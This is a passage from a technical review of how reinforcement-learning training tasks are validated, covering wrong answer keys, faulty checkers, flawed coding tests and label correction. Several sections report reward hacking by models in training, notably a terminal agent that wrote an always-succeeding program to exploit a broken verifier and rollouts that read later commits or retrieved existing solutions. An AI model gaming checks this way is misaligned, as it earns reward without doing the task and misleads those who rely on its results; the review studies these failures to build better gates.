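Conventions usually need a reader, either a person or a language model. Someone who compares "more than ten" with a condition that includes ten can spot the fault in the pens template without sampling a single instance. The audit by Sileo and colleagues contains several faults of this kind:

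- A Reasoning Gym template writes −2² when it means (−2)², so the key is 4 while the usual reading gives −4.
- A template in SynLogic, the collection of logic puzzles, evaluates repeated powers from left to right. It would compute 2 to the power 3 to the power 2 as 64, but the standard convention gives 512.
- A SynLogic number puzzle rounds division down, so it can present 3 and 2 as a pair whose quotient is 1.

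A reader comparing the text with the code can miss a convention that seems natural in both. The comparison also can't show that a problem has an answer, since the text and code may describe the same impossible situation.

### Problems with no answer or several

A program can test whether a problem is well posed by searching for every answer that satisfies the text. If it finds none, the text is contradictory. If it finds more than one, a checker with a single stored answer will reject correct rollouts that give a different one.

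Contradictions between a problem and its stored answer can be common. One SynLogic puzzle asks for a grid of numbers that obeys "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells. Its generator fills in the grid and then picks each sign at random, so with the default four signs, only one stored solution in sixteen obeys them all. A Reasoning Gym template asks for the missing angle of a convex polygon but sometimes produces an angle over 180°, which no convex polygon can have.

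A puzzle with several correct answers can be kept if the checker tests each answer against the puzzle's rules. *RLVE* (2025), a set of generated training environments, does this for Sudoku instead of comparing the solution with one stored grid. If the checker needs a single answer, the generator can keep only instances that have one. Reasoning Core, Sileo and colleagues' collection, does this for an exercise about a missing line in a proof, keeping an instance only if exactly one of the candidate lines completes the proof.

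The pens template passes because its text determines exactly one price for every order. A reversed version, "How many pens cost exactly $18?", would fail if the search used the template's own code, because that code returns $18 for both nine and ten pens.

### Testing the checker

The next gate gives the checker rewrites of the key that it should accept and near misses that it should reject.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checker configurations, two of them from Hugging Face's Math-Verify library. Starting from 4,990 reference answers, Xin applied changes that preserve their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal. Any rejection was therefore a false negative, so no person had to judge it.

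| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison after tidying | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Unsimplified expressions it could not read |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX formulas | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX version, so most of them should be easy to fix. The second checker never rejected an equivalent answer that it could parse, but it crashed or returned no result on the other 12.7%. An audit that counted crashes and missing results as rejections would misdiagnose these failures, and it would count a crash on a wrong answer as a correct rejection.

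The near misses revealed a fault in the same checker. It allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 but accepted every one it judged when the key was 10,000 or more. A gate that tested near misses only on keys below 10,000 would have missed this fault.

These acceptance rates depend on the mix of rewrites, and models don't produce all rewrites equally often. About 2,000 of the reference answers were artificial. Excluding them narrows the range to 57.5–88.3% and reverses the order of the top two checkers.

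Studies of real model outputs give a better idea of the errors in training. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites one in which rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. On general science questions, the checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. The survey also cites an audit that found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

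The pens template also passes this gate. The test uses the stored key as the correct answer, so for ten pens it confirms that the checker accepts "$18.00" and rejects $20.

### Agreement among models and inspection by people

Some tasks come from textbooks or websites and have no solution code to test. For these, several language models can each solve the problem, and a program can compare their most common answer with the key. The same comparison works for templates. Most capable models would probably answer $20 for ten pens, so the program would flag the key.

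A disagreement is a reason to check the task, but it doesn't prove that the key is wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 problems and 73.33% of those from the AIME 2024 competition. Adding models helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. In another study, nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Zhu and Kang used both models and hand-checked samples to re-verify their wrong keys.

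Human reviewers can settle disagreements, and they find many errors. Gupta and Joshi report wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval problems and errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of judgments on individual steps of mathematical reasoning. *RREDCoT* (2026) gives an error rate of 15, presumably percent, for open-rs, a mathematics training set. Nearly all of the open-rs questions that looked easy but were marked "Hard" and had no worked solution had wrong answers. Problems that look easy but that models keep failing are therefore good ones to review first.

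Inspectors should work out the answer before they see the key. Asking them only whether a problem looks acceptable gives unreliable results. In *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), five experts screened mathematics problems about wireless communication, and their decisions on which to include had a kappa of 0.164, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Reviewers can also inspect the checker's verdicts. For *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model wrote a checking program for each theorem, and one of the researchers judged 177 real model outputs by hand. The researcher confirmed 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections. This is good evidence that the checkers are accurate as a group, although with two errors in 101 acceptances, the true error rate for acceptances could still be about 6%. The dataset covers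 3,485 theorems, so an audit of this size can't rule out that some individual checkers always fail.

A person would need about 246 hours to solve 59 instances from each of 50 templates, at five minutes per instance. It makes more sense for programs and models to solve the large samples, and for people to examine the disagreements plus a small random sample of the agreements.

### How real collections check their templates

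Template collections differ greatly in how much checking they report. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 mathematics templates. It describes their problems as "Correct by Construction" and lists verification as not applicable. A program computes each answer key by a method such as exhaustive counting, grid search or image analysis.

That is reasonable only if each method works for every parameter. One template uses a grid search to count how often two curves cross. If the search checks only whether the difference between the curves changes sign from one grid point to the next, it would miss two crossings that fall between the same two points. This error would affect only some pairs of curves, like the fault at ten pens. A second solver with a finer grid would reveal many of these cases.

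Sileo and colleagues confirmed serious faults in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym templates at their default settings, and in nine SynLogic templates. Each Reasoning Gym template has its own checker, and Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, make automatic verification a design principle and promise unambiguous rewards. None of the 13 faulty templates generates the decimal sums in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. The audit doesn't measure the share of wrong answer keys, because some faults affect every instance of a template and others only a few.

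Sileo and colleagues had developed the audit for Reasoning Core, which has 50 templates. Large language models reviewed each template's code, text, answer keys and checker. Separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered sampled instances. A stronger model and then a person examined every case in which it failed to earn the full reward. The researchers reproduced each confirmed fault by hand and added an automatic test to stop it from returning. They repeated the process until the final reviews found no further serious faults. We can't use these results to rank the three collections, because the researchers had already corrected their own.

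The sampling step used only the two easiest difficulty levels, where mistakes are easier to recognize, so it could miss faults that appear only in harder instances. It also covered only lost rewards, so it could never flag a checker that accepts wrong answers, such as the one in Reasoning Gym that gives full marks to any non-empty answer to a yes-or-no question about a simulated grid. Reviewing the code or deliberately submitting wrong answers can reveal such a fault. Reasoning Core's automatic tests include a version of the second method, which checks that a template doesn't accept every answer taken from other instances.

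### Loosening a gate by degrees

The best evidence that a gate can decide the outcome of training comes from self-play, in which a model writes its own tasks. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base both to write Python programs with inputs (as proposer) and to predict their outputs (as solver). The gate admitted a program only if it ran and printed the same output twice.

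The researchers compared rewarding the solver for matching the program's actual output with rewarding it for agreeing with the other answers in its group of 16. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output. The table shows final accuracy when the proposer and solver used the same kind of reward.

| Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
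|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Actual output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Actual output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Without the gate, the Python model collapsed even when the reward used the actual output. The proposer received more reward when the solver failed, and it began writing programs whose output depended on details such as the order of a set. The solver couldn't predict these outputs, so it could no longer learn from the reward. In the artificial language, where ambiguous programs are impossible, the model rewarded for the actual output stayed near its starting accuracy.

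Pu and colleagues then loosened the gate by degrees, using the agreement reward. They admitted each failing program with a probability called the leak rate, which they set to seven values from 0 to 1. The damage appeared in stages:

- **At 0.05,** the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate output-prediction problems hardly changed, at 0.668 compared with 0.674 under the strict gate.
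- **Between 0.20 and 0.40,** that accuracy fell from 0.651 to 0.004. A broader score that included other kinds of problem was still slightly above its starting level at 0.40.
- **By 0.70,** the broader score had fallen below its starting level too.

Anyone tracking only the broader score would therefore have missed the collapse at 0.40. When the researchers loosened the gate after 150 strict steps, raising the leak rate to 0.05, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. Oddly, this did more damage than a leak rate of 0.05 from the start, so chance differences between runs may be large.

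We can't infer from these thresholds how many wrong keys an ordinary dataset can contain. The leak rate is the share of failing programs that the gate admits, not the share of bad tasks in the pool. At a leak rate of 0.40, failing programs make up 29% of newly admitted tasks if half of all proposals fail, but 78% if nine in ten do. The agreement reward also doesn't depend on the correct output. And a self-play model can respond to a loose gate by writing more bad tasks, which can't happen with a fixed set of templates.

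### What strict gates cost

A gate that requires a second solver to match the key also removes sound problems that the solver can't solve. The solver Zhou and colleagues used correctly answered 58.9% of the easy problems and 38.1% of the hard ones in their benchmark of textbook problems. At those rates, the gate would discard about 41% of sound easy problems and 62% of sound hard ones. If 5% of the hard problems had wrong keys, they would make up only about 8% of the hard problems discarded.

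Zhou and colleagues then showed the model its failed program next to the reference program, asked it to revise its reasoning, and let it try again up to six times. This recovered 20.8% of the new problems that no first attempt had solved, and they used these problems for reinforcement learning. Solving a problem this way is weaker evidence that the problem is sound, because a model that has seen the reference is no longer an independent solver and may find a way to justify a flawed problem.

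Templates offer another way to keep hard problems. A slow but simple method, such as trying every possibility, can check the solution code on small instances, and the same code can then generate larger instances that no second solver can handle. This check catches only faults that also appear at small sizes, so faults such as the off-by-one errors Xin found, which begin only when the answer reaches 10,000, would still need separate tests with large numbers.

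## Validation gates for tasks graded by tests or environments

Coding tasks usually have no single right answer that a second solver could confirm. A typical task gives the model a software repository and a bug report, called an issue, and asks for a patch, a set of edits that fixes the bug. The reward depends on hidden tests, which usually come from the developers who fixed the bug. Those developers' patch serves as the reference fix.

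Most collections run a task's tests twice before admitting it. At least one test must fail on the original code, so that doing nothing earns no reward, and all the tests must pass once the reference fix is applied. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this gate to 21,099 tasks from three public collections and rejected 15.3% of them. The reference fix failed its own tests in 1,652 cases.

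The gate tries only two patches, though, and a model in training writes thousands of others. It can't detect tests that accept wrong patches or tests that reject correct ones. Liu and colleagues found both kinds among the tasks that passed:

- A user of the image library Pillow reports that inverting a black-and-white image causes an error. The only test of the fix calls the function and ignores the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged earns the reward.
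- Another user reports that a program's help text leaves out an option. The test expects the help function to return its text, as in the reference fix, instead of printing it. A patch that adds the option to the printed text solves the problem but earns nothing.

### How the SWE-Gym audit worked

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured how often these faults occur in SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 GitHub tasks for training coding agents. After removing duplicates and unusable tasks, they audited 2,265.

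Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol separately judged every assertion in the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing. An assertion is a single condition that a test checks, such as that a function returns 5. The models looked for assertions that could reject a patch that met the requirements in the issue. Neither was shown how often any model had solved the task.

For each suspect assertion, each model wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the disputed detail, then ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected a patch that the model that wrote it considered a reasonable reading of the issue. For 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, the models reviewed each other's patches and debated, which cleared 171 of the tasks.

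Zhang and colleagues repaired flawed tasks where possible by adding the missing requirement to the issue. In one case, a user had complained that removing a nonexistent permission raised no error, and the test required an exact error message that the issue did not give. Adding one sentence with the message took Qwen3.5-9B, the model they later trained, from zero successes in eight attempts to seven. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 succeeded. The rest failed, often because they gave away part of the solution or left a fault in place, and the researchers removed those tasks. The audited collection has 1,087 tasks.

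They also searched the patches that Qwen3.5-9B wrote before training for wrong ones that passed. A patch counted as a false positive only if both models judged it wrong and a script confirmed this. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the patch. This method catches patches that break something that used to work but misses incomplete fixes.

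### What the audit found

Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. In about half of these, the test required behaviour the issue did not ask for. Other tests depended on unstated function names, exact strings or arbitrary design choices.

The flaws were far more common in tasks that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight attempts than in those it sometimes solved. The table gives the share of flawed tasks under several definitions. The first and third rows leave out tasks that the researchers repaired.

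| Definition of a flawed task | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Main definition | 74% | 20% |
| Including repaired tasks | 83% | 28% |
| Only flaws that both models confirmed | 68% | 13% |
| Labels by people in an earlier study | 61% | 21% |

A task that a model never solves is therefore more likely to be mislabelled than merely hard. The human labels are the most important evidence because they show that the pattern doesn't depend on the judgment of language models.

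False positives were common at every difficulty level. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26.1% were confirmed false positives and the two models left another 37.3% unresolved, so the true share could be well above a quarter.

The audit's verdicts are less reliable for sometimes-solved tasks, which matter most in training. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspect assertions without seeing the verdicts. They agreed that the assertion tested something neither the issue nor the repository settled in all eight cases from never-solved tasks, but in only 25 of the 37 from sometimes-solved tasks. The audit may therefore overstate the number of flawed tasks among those that are sometimes solved.

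### Which flawed tasks change the model

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 512 of the original tasks, in three runs with groups of eight rollouts. Of the 3,840 groups, 2,365 had mixed rewards and so produced an update.

| Flawed tasks | Number | Share of all tasks | Groups with an update | Share of all such groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 57 | 11.1% | 21 | 0.9% |
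| Sometimes solved before training | 85 | 16.6% | 461 | 19.5% |

The never-solved tasks mostly wasted computing time. The sometimes-solved ones supplied almost a fifth of the groups that changed the model, or 12.2% counting only flaws that both models confirmed.

In one task from the data library pandas, such an update rewarded matching the exact wording of a warning. The task was to add a warning when users pass data in an outdated way. The issue does not specify the wording, but the hidden test accepts only the developers' sentence. In one group, all eight rollouts added a warning. Two matched the sentence and passed, while four failed only because they worded it differently. The update therefore made the developers' sentence more likely and four reasonable fixes less likely.

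To see how often this happened, the researchers switched off the suspect assertions and reran the tests on rollouts that had received no reward. They could do this fully for 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks, where 30% of the failed rollouts then passed. Of the 49 groups with an update, 26 contained at least one such rollout. This suggests that many of these updates penalized correct patches, though it isn't proof, because wrong patches can also pass the remaining tests.

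A task that the model almost never solves can also mislead it in the rare cases when the task produces an update. In one such task, the issue concerns a single function, but a test also checks a second. Thirty of 40 rollouts failed only the test of the second function. The one rollout that earned the reward had also changed the second function, although the issue did not ask for that change.

### Why filtering by pass rate is not enough

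Many training recipes drop tasks that the model never solves. On these 512 tasks, that would remove 57 of the 142 flawed ones (40%), but only 21 of the 482 groups through which flawed tasks changed the model (4%).

The filter fails because a test that accepts some correct fixes and rejects others produces mixed rewards. A wrong answer key also produces mixed rewards when only some rollouts match it.

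Such a filter also removes hard tasks that are sound. When Zhang and colleagues trained on audited tasks, 6.9% of the groups that produced an update came from tasks the model had never solved before training. The reward on these tasks was attainable, and the model learned to earn it on some of them.

Dropping unsolved tasks can still save computing time. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, a run that retired tasks after three groups with no successes averaged 53.2% on held-out tasks, and a run that kept them averaged 53.9%. That difference is within the normal variation between their runs, which is expected if the retired tasks rarely produced an update.

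Some recipes instead concentrate on the hardest problems. *DRIVE* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) ended training with the 72, then 50, then 25 hardest of 175 programming-contest problems, and the model's success rate on 33 new problems from the contest site Codeforces rose from 11.2% to 18.2%. Contest problems specify the required output precisely, and these came with thorough tests. In SWE-Gym, by contrast, choosing the tasks that a model never solves would select mostly mislabelled ones.

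### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues built four sets of 512 tasks to find out whether the audit improves training. The original and audited sets had the same number of never-solved tasks and almost the same average pass rate before training. The filtered set replaced the 77 never-solved tasks in the original set with tasks the model sometimes solved. The fourth set added tests against false positives to the audited tasks.

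Each set had three training runs of 80 steps. The researchers tested the best checkpoint from each run on two benchmarks of GitHub issues. SWE-bench Verified contains tasks that people have screened, and SWE-bench Pro is harder and covers several programming languages. The table gives the average share of attempts that solved a task.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain in points |
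|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 |
| Original, filtered by pass rate | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 |

The audited set led the original by 2.4 points on Verified and 2.7 on Pro. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every audited run beat every original run on the average of the two benchmarks. If the sets were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in twenty, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that the audited set is better.

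Choosing the best checkpoint made the gap between training on the original tasks and training on the audited tasks look smaller. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the model started at 46.8%. Training on the original tasks raised its score to a peak of 52.5% at step 30, but the score fell to 48.0% by step 80. Training on the audited tasks raised it to 53.0% by step 80. About 28% of the original tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes. These faulty tests didn't make training collapse, but the model lost most of its early gain.

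The original set was also cleaner than a typical one. The researchers had removed many tasks with vague issues before sampling it, and had limited never-solved tasks, which made up 54% of the pool, to 15% of the set. An audit might help more on an unscreened collection.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the audit helped. The audit removed tasks that rewarded the wrong details, and it also replaced hopelessly hard tasks with solvable ones. Repairs probably contributed little, since only 42 of the audited tasks had been repaired. The number of groups that produced an update can't explain the gain, because the filtered set had the most such groups.

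The evidence that the filter doesn't help is weaker. One of the three runs trained on the filtered set ended 5.7 points below the untrained model on Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, above the original set's. The audited set's lead over the filtered set is better supported. It averages 3.1 points and remains at least 1.6 points if any single run is left out.

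### Adding tests that catch wrong patches

For the fourth set, Zhang and colleagues turned the scripts that had exposed false positives into new tests. They kept a test only if it accepted the reference fix and every passing patch they had not confirmed as wrong. This left 493 tests on 143 of the 512 tasks.

The new tests lowered the training reward on those tasks by about 13 points. The reward fell by about as much when the researchers applied the tests to patches from runs trained without them. The model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the models trained without them in the two comparisons, so it had barely adapted. Its benchmark scores didn't change detectably either.

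This result doesn't show that false positives are harmless. The new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives in a sample of training patches, so most wrong patches still earned the reward. The benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so they might not show an improvement. More reassuringly, the share of passing patches on these tasks that the new tests rejected stayed at about 19% throughout training, so false positives did not spread. They did not spread with leaky tests on short programming problems either.

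Liu and colleagues did find a benefit from stricter tests. They took 4,889 tasks whose tests accepted at least one wrong patch and had a model strengthen the tests. Then they trained Qwen3.5-4B once with the old tests and once with the new ones. The model trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified at step 200, while the one trained with the old tests scored at most 55.5% through step 350.

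Every task in Liu and colleagues' experiment had loose tests, while Zhang and colleagues added tests to only 28% of their tasks. Liu and colleagues' new tests also targeted shortcuts that leave the issue unsolved, which Zhang and colleagues' method could not detect. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but so could chance, because Liu and colleagues ran each condition only once.

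Even with the old tests, the model improved from about 47%. So a model can still learn a good deal from tests that accept some wrong patches on every task, as long as no single trick passes most of the tests.

### Judging whole tasks

The loose tests in that experiment came from a broader audit. For each of the 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual gate, Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model the issue, the tests and the reference fix. The model wrote plausible but wrong patches, as well as correct patches that differed from the reference, and scored both kinds with the program that computes the training reward.

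| Verdict | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 35.1% |
| Accepted after rewriting the issue | 6.9% |
| Tests accept a wrong patch | 30.0% |
| Tests reject a correct patch | 17.6% |
| Tests check something other than the issue | 5.0% |
| Reference fix does not solve the issue | 5.2% |

In this audit, more tests were too loose than too strict, whereas more than half of the SWE-Gym tasks had tests that were too strict. The two audits covered different collections and used different methods. This one gave each task a single verdict and rewrote the issue if its only problem was a missing requirement, while Zhang and colleagues counted a missing requirement as a flaw. An error rate from one audit therefore can't be applied to another collection.

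How tasks are written also affects which errors remain. In Scale-SWE, one of the three collections, a model wrote each issue from the tests so that the issue would mention whatever the tests required. Few of its issues needed rewriting. But matching an issue to its tests doesn't stop the tests from accepting wrong patches, and Scale-SWE had the highest share of loose tests, at 35.5%.

Liu and colleagues compared training on 7,500 accepted tasks with training on an equal number that had passed only the usual gate. Training on the accepted tasks gave better scores on SWE-bench Verified at all five checkpoints. But the judge had rejected about 91% of the tasks in the comparison set, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit of filtering an ordinary mixture.

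*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, tests a judge that rates whole tasks without having to prove each fault with a patch. Measured against human labels, the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91% on whether instructions were clear but only 81% on whether the tests matched the instructions. Training on the tasks the judge approved improved an internal model on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual benchmark, but not on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that tasks that were never solved were more often low quality, which supports the SWE-Gym result with a different judge and different tasks.

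### Generated tests and generated bugs

Programming contests make validation easier because the problem statement defines the correct output, and many problems come with several accepted solutions. In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, including extreme cases. They kept an input only if two accepted solutions gave the same output within the time and memory limits. If too many of a program's inputs failed, the model revised the program, up to three times.

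Agreement between two solutions is weaker evidence when a problem has several right answers, as about a quarter of Codeforces problems do. These problems need a checking program. In a sample of 700 of them, only 334 of the checkers written by a language model accepted more than 95% of test cases. After a second round of review and correction, 426 did, leaving 39% of the problems without a usable checker.

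On a separate collection of contest problems, the new tests rejected 87.8% of wrong programs, while the public tests alone rejected 47.2%. This comparison is biased toward the new tests, because Fu and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it also passed them. Qwen3-4B solved 54.1% of a benchmark's problems before training. After 65 steps, it solved 59.1% when trained with the new tests and 57.3% when trained with existing ones. The difference between the two runs is small, and their training problems were not identical.

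Another way to get a reliable reference solution is to start with working code and break it. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B insert bugs into Python repositories. A bug was valid if the edit applied, the tests were unchanged, the test suite still ran and at least one previously passing test now failed. Between 75% and 84% of the generated bugs met these conditions. Every valid bug has a known fix, which is to restore the original code, but the gate doesn't check whether the tests would also accept a bad fix.

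Wolf and colleagues also wanted bugs of medium difficulty, which they measured with three attempts per bug. Each attempt could take tens of minutes, so for training they taught a small classifier to predict difficulty and rewarded the bug-writing model for high predictions. On new repositories, the share of bugs that the solver fixed in one or two of three attempts doubled from 9.8% to 19.6%, but the share of valid bugs fell from 83.6% to 75.1%. This was a single run, but it illustrates that selecting bugs for difficulty doesn't ensure they are valid.

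### Terminals and websites

In a terminal task, the model types commands to bring a computer into a required state, and a script checks the result. The usual gate runs a reference solution in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the environment. This gate can reject far more tasks than the equivalent one for GitHub issues. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), 15,389 of 36,846 tasks passed. Of all the tasks, 24.0% had a solution that failed the tests, 22.6% timed out, and 11.5% had an environment that failed to build.

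*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) adds a rule that hidden tests may not introduce requirements missing from the instructions, which addresses the most common fault in SWE-Gym. *T1* (2026) then audits the resulting tasks for their verifier, solution, instructions and value, and selects about 15,000 for training.

*Endless Terminals* (2026) keeps a generated task only if OpenAI's o3 solves it at least once in 16 attempts. This filter removes impossible tasks, but it also removes sound ones that are too hard for o3. One success also shows only that some answer earns the reward.

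A case in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) shows why that is not enough. The model had to write a replacement for a program that compares software version numbers, and the verifier checked whether the two programs agreed. But the supplied program was broken and reported success for every comparison. The model detected this, wrote a program that always reported success, and earned the full reward.

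Checking that a task fails when nothing is submitted would probably not have caught this fault, since without a replacement program there is nothing to compare. A stronger gate would also submit a few trivial answers, such as an empty file or a program with constant output, and reject the task if any of them passed. The simpler check is still worth running, because Zhang and colleagues found that two of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept an empty patch.

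In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) combined the gate with automatic repair for synthetic websites. They generated 500 sites with 6,842 tasks, such as placing an order, and found an average of 12.4 defects per site, including broken links, invalid data, missing buttons and facts that differed between pages. Programs and language models located the defects, and a repair step fixed them in order of severity and of how many other defects depended on them. They repeated this until no critical defect remained and every task had a sequence of actions that completed it.

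The share of feasible tasks rose from 48.6% to 94.8%, and models trained on the repaired sites performed better. Like a reference fix, the required sequence of actions proves that success is possible, but not that the success condition rejects every wrong sequence.

### Closing leaks in the environment

A coding environment can also contain the answer. Many repositories include their full version history, so a single command can display the later commit that fixed the bug. In one unprotected run by Liu and colleagues, the share of rollouts that looked at later commits grew from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Looking at them raised the average reward by 0.30. This behavior spread more than exploiting gaps in individual test suites did because it worked on many tasks.

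The gate is to delete the later history, block network access and confirm that both measures worked. Confirmation matters because deletion can fail without an error message. In an earlier run, Liu and colleagues discovered only after 240 steps that the history was still there. The drawback of blocking the network is that nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that need it.

Models can find existing solutions despite such measures. The Qwen Team had removed later commits and disabled the network for tasks that did not need it, yet 4.3% of its model's rollouts retrieved part of an existing solution. Those rollouts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. Checking a task before training can't rule out behaviour that the model discovers later.

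### What the gates cost

The table shows what each gate required and what percentage of tasks it rejected. The percentages come from different task collections, so they can't be used to rank the gates.

| Gate | Share rejected | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original code fails, reference fix passes (Liu and colleagues) | 15% | Two runs of the tests |
| Reference solution passes (terminal tasks) | 58% | Building and running a container |
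| Audit of every assertion (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) | 52% | At least $1.30 per task |
| Judge that writes trial patches (Liu and colleagues) | 58% of tasks that passed the usual gate | One session with a 27B model per task |
| Two accepted solutions agree (Fu and colleagues) | About 1% of problems | Up to three rounds of test generation |
| Inserted bug breaks a test (Wolf and colleagues) | 16–25% | A run of the test suite |
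| Every web task has a working sequence (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues) | 51% infeasible before repair, 5% after | Repeated checks and repairs by models |

At $1.30 per task, the SWE-Gym audit cost at least $2,900, excluding the cost of having GPT-6.1 Sol write and run patches. By comparison, each training run on the original or audited tasks took 168 to 401 GPU-hours. A cheaper audit may be possible using only one model's initial rating, without running any patches. Claude's initial rating agreed with the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's on 95%. Nobody has yet tested whether tasks chosen this way train a model as well.

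Rejecting tasks also reduces the training data, but repair can recover many of them. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests of 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks they had rejected as too loose, typically in about 30 model turns each. But they confirmed only that the new tests still accepted the reference fix and rejected the original code, so some of these tests may still accept the same wrong patches.

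## Finding and correcting wrong labels during training

Some wrong answer keys and faulty checks get through all the screening before training. Training provides new evidence of these errors, because researchers can compare thousands of the model's own attempts with the stored keys. Several methods use these comparisons to correct keys or rewards during a run, but most have evidence for only one kind of error.

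### Replacing a key with the majority answer

Yang and colleagues found that accuracy at first rises about equally fast on problems with right and wrong answer keys. In their run with half the keys wrong, the model's most common answer became correct on more than 60% of problems of each kind, so it was correct more often than the keys. Their method, online label refinement (OLR), therefore replaces some keys with the model's most common answer.

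OLR trains on the original keys for the first few passes through the data, five in the best-performing setting. Meanwhile, it records each problem's majority answer and the share of rollouts that give it. After that, it replaces a key when two conditions hold:

- The share has been rising. A straight line fitted to the shares must have a slope above a threshold, for which 0.05 per pass worked best.
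- The current majority answer is also the one that has most often been the majority so far.

Suppose a problem's key is 12 but the correct answer is 15. Over five passes, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 of eight rollouts give 15, and 15 is the majority answer each time. The fitted slope of the share giving 15 is 0.10 per pass, so OLR changes the key to 15. If all eight rollouts had given 15 from the start, the slope would be zero and the wrong key would stay. That would do little harm, because eight identical answers produce no update under either key.

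Yang and colleagues tested OLR on Qwen3-4B-Base with 800 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, on which the untrained model averaged 24.8. Inactive keys are those the model almost never produces.

| Wrong keys | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with OLR | Active, GRPO | Active, with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
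| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

OLR helped in all ten comparisons, but its gains were erratic. With active keys, the model did better when 50% were wrong than when 30% were. Extra wrong keys shouldn't help, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. With 4,000 problems and half the keys wrong, OLR gained 3.6 points on active keys and 5.6 on inactive ones.

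Training on majority answers instead of the keys scored only 36.9. Keeping only the examples with the smallest loss, a standard remedy for wrong labels in image classification, did far worse, scoring 18.1 with active keys. In RLVR, a small loss often means that every rollout got the same reward, so this method keeps the problems the model learns least from.

OLR needs several passes over the same problems. It can't build up a history for a template that generates new instances every time.

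### When the majority is wrong

The two conditions detect growing, stable agreement among rollouts, but the shared answer can be wrong. If the model misinterprets "more than ten pens" as "ten or more" in most rollouts, and this error becomes more common, OLR will replace a correct key of $20 with $18. Yang and colleagues' proof that the replacements are reliable requires the correct answer to be more probable than any wrong answer.

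When the model's most probable answer is wrong, sampling more rollouts makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. If a wrong answer has a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, the wrong answer wins an outright majority 59% of the time with eight rollouts and 93% of the time with 64.

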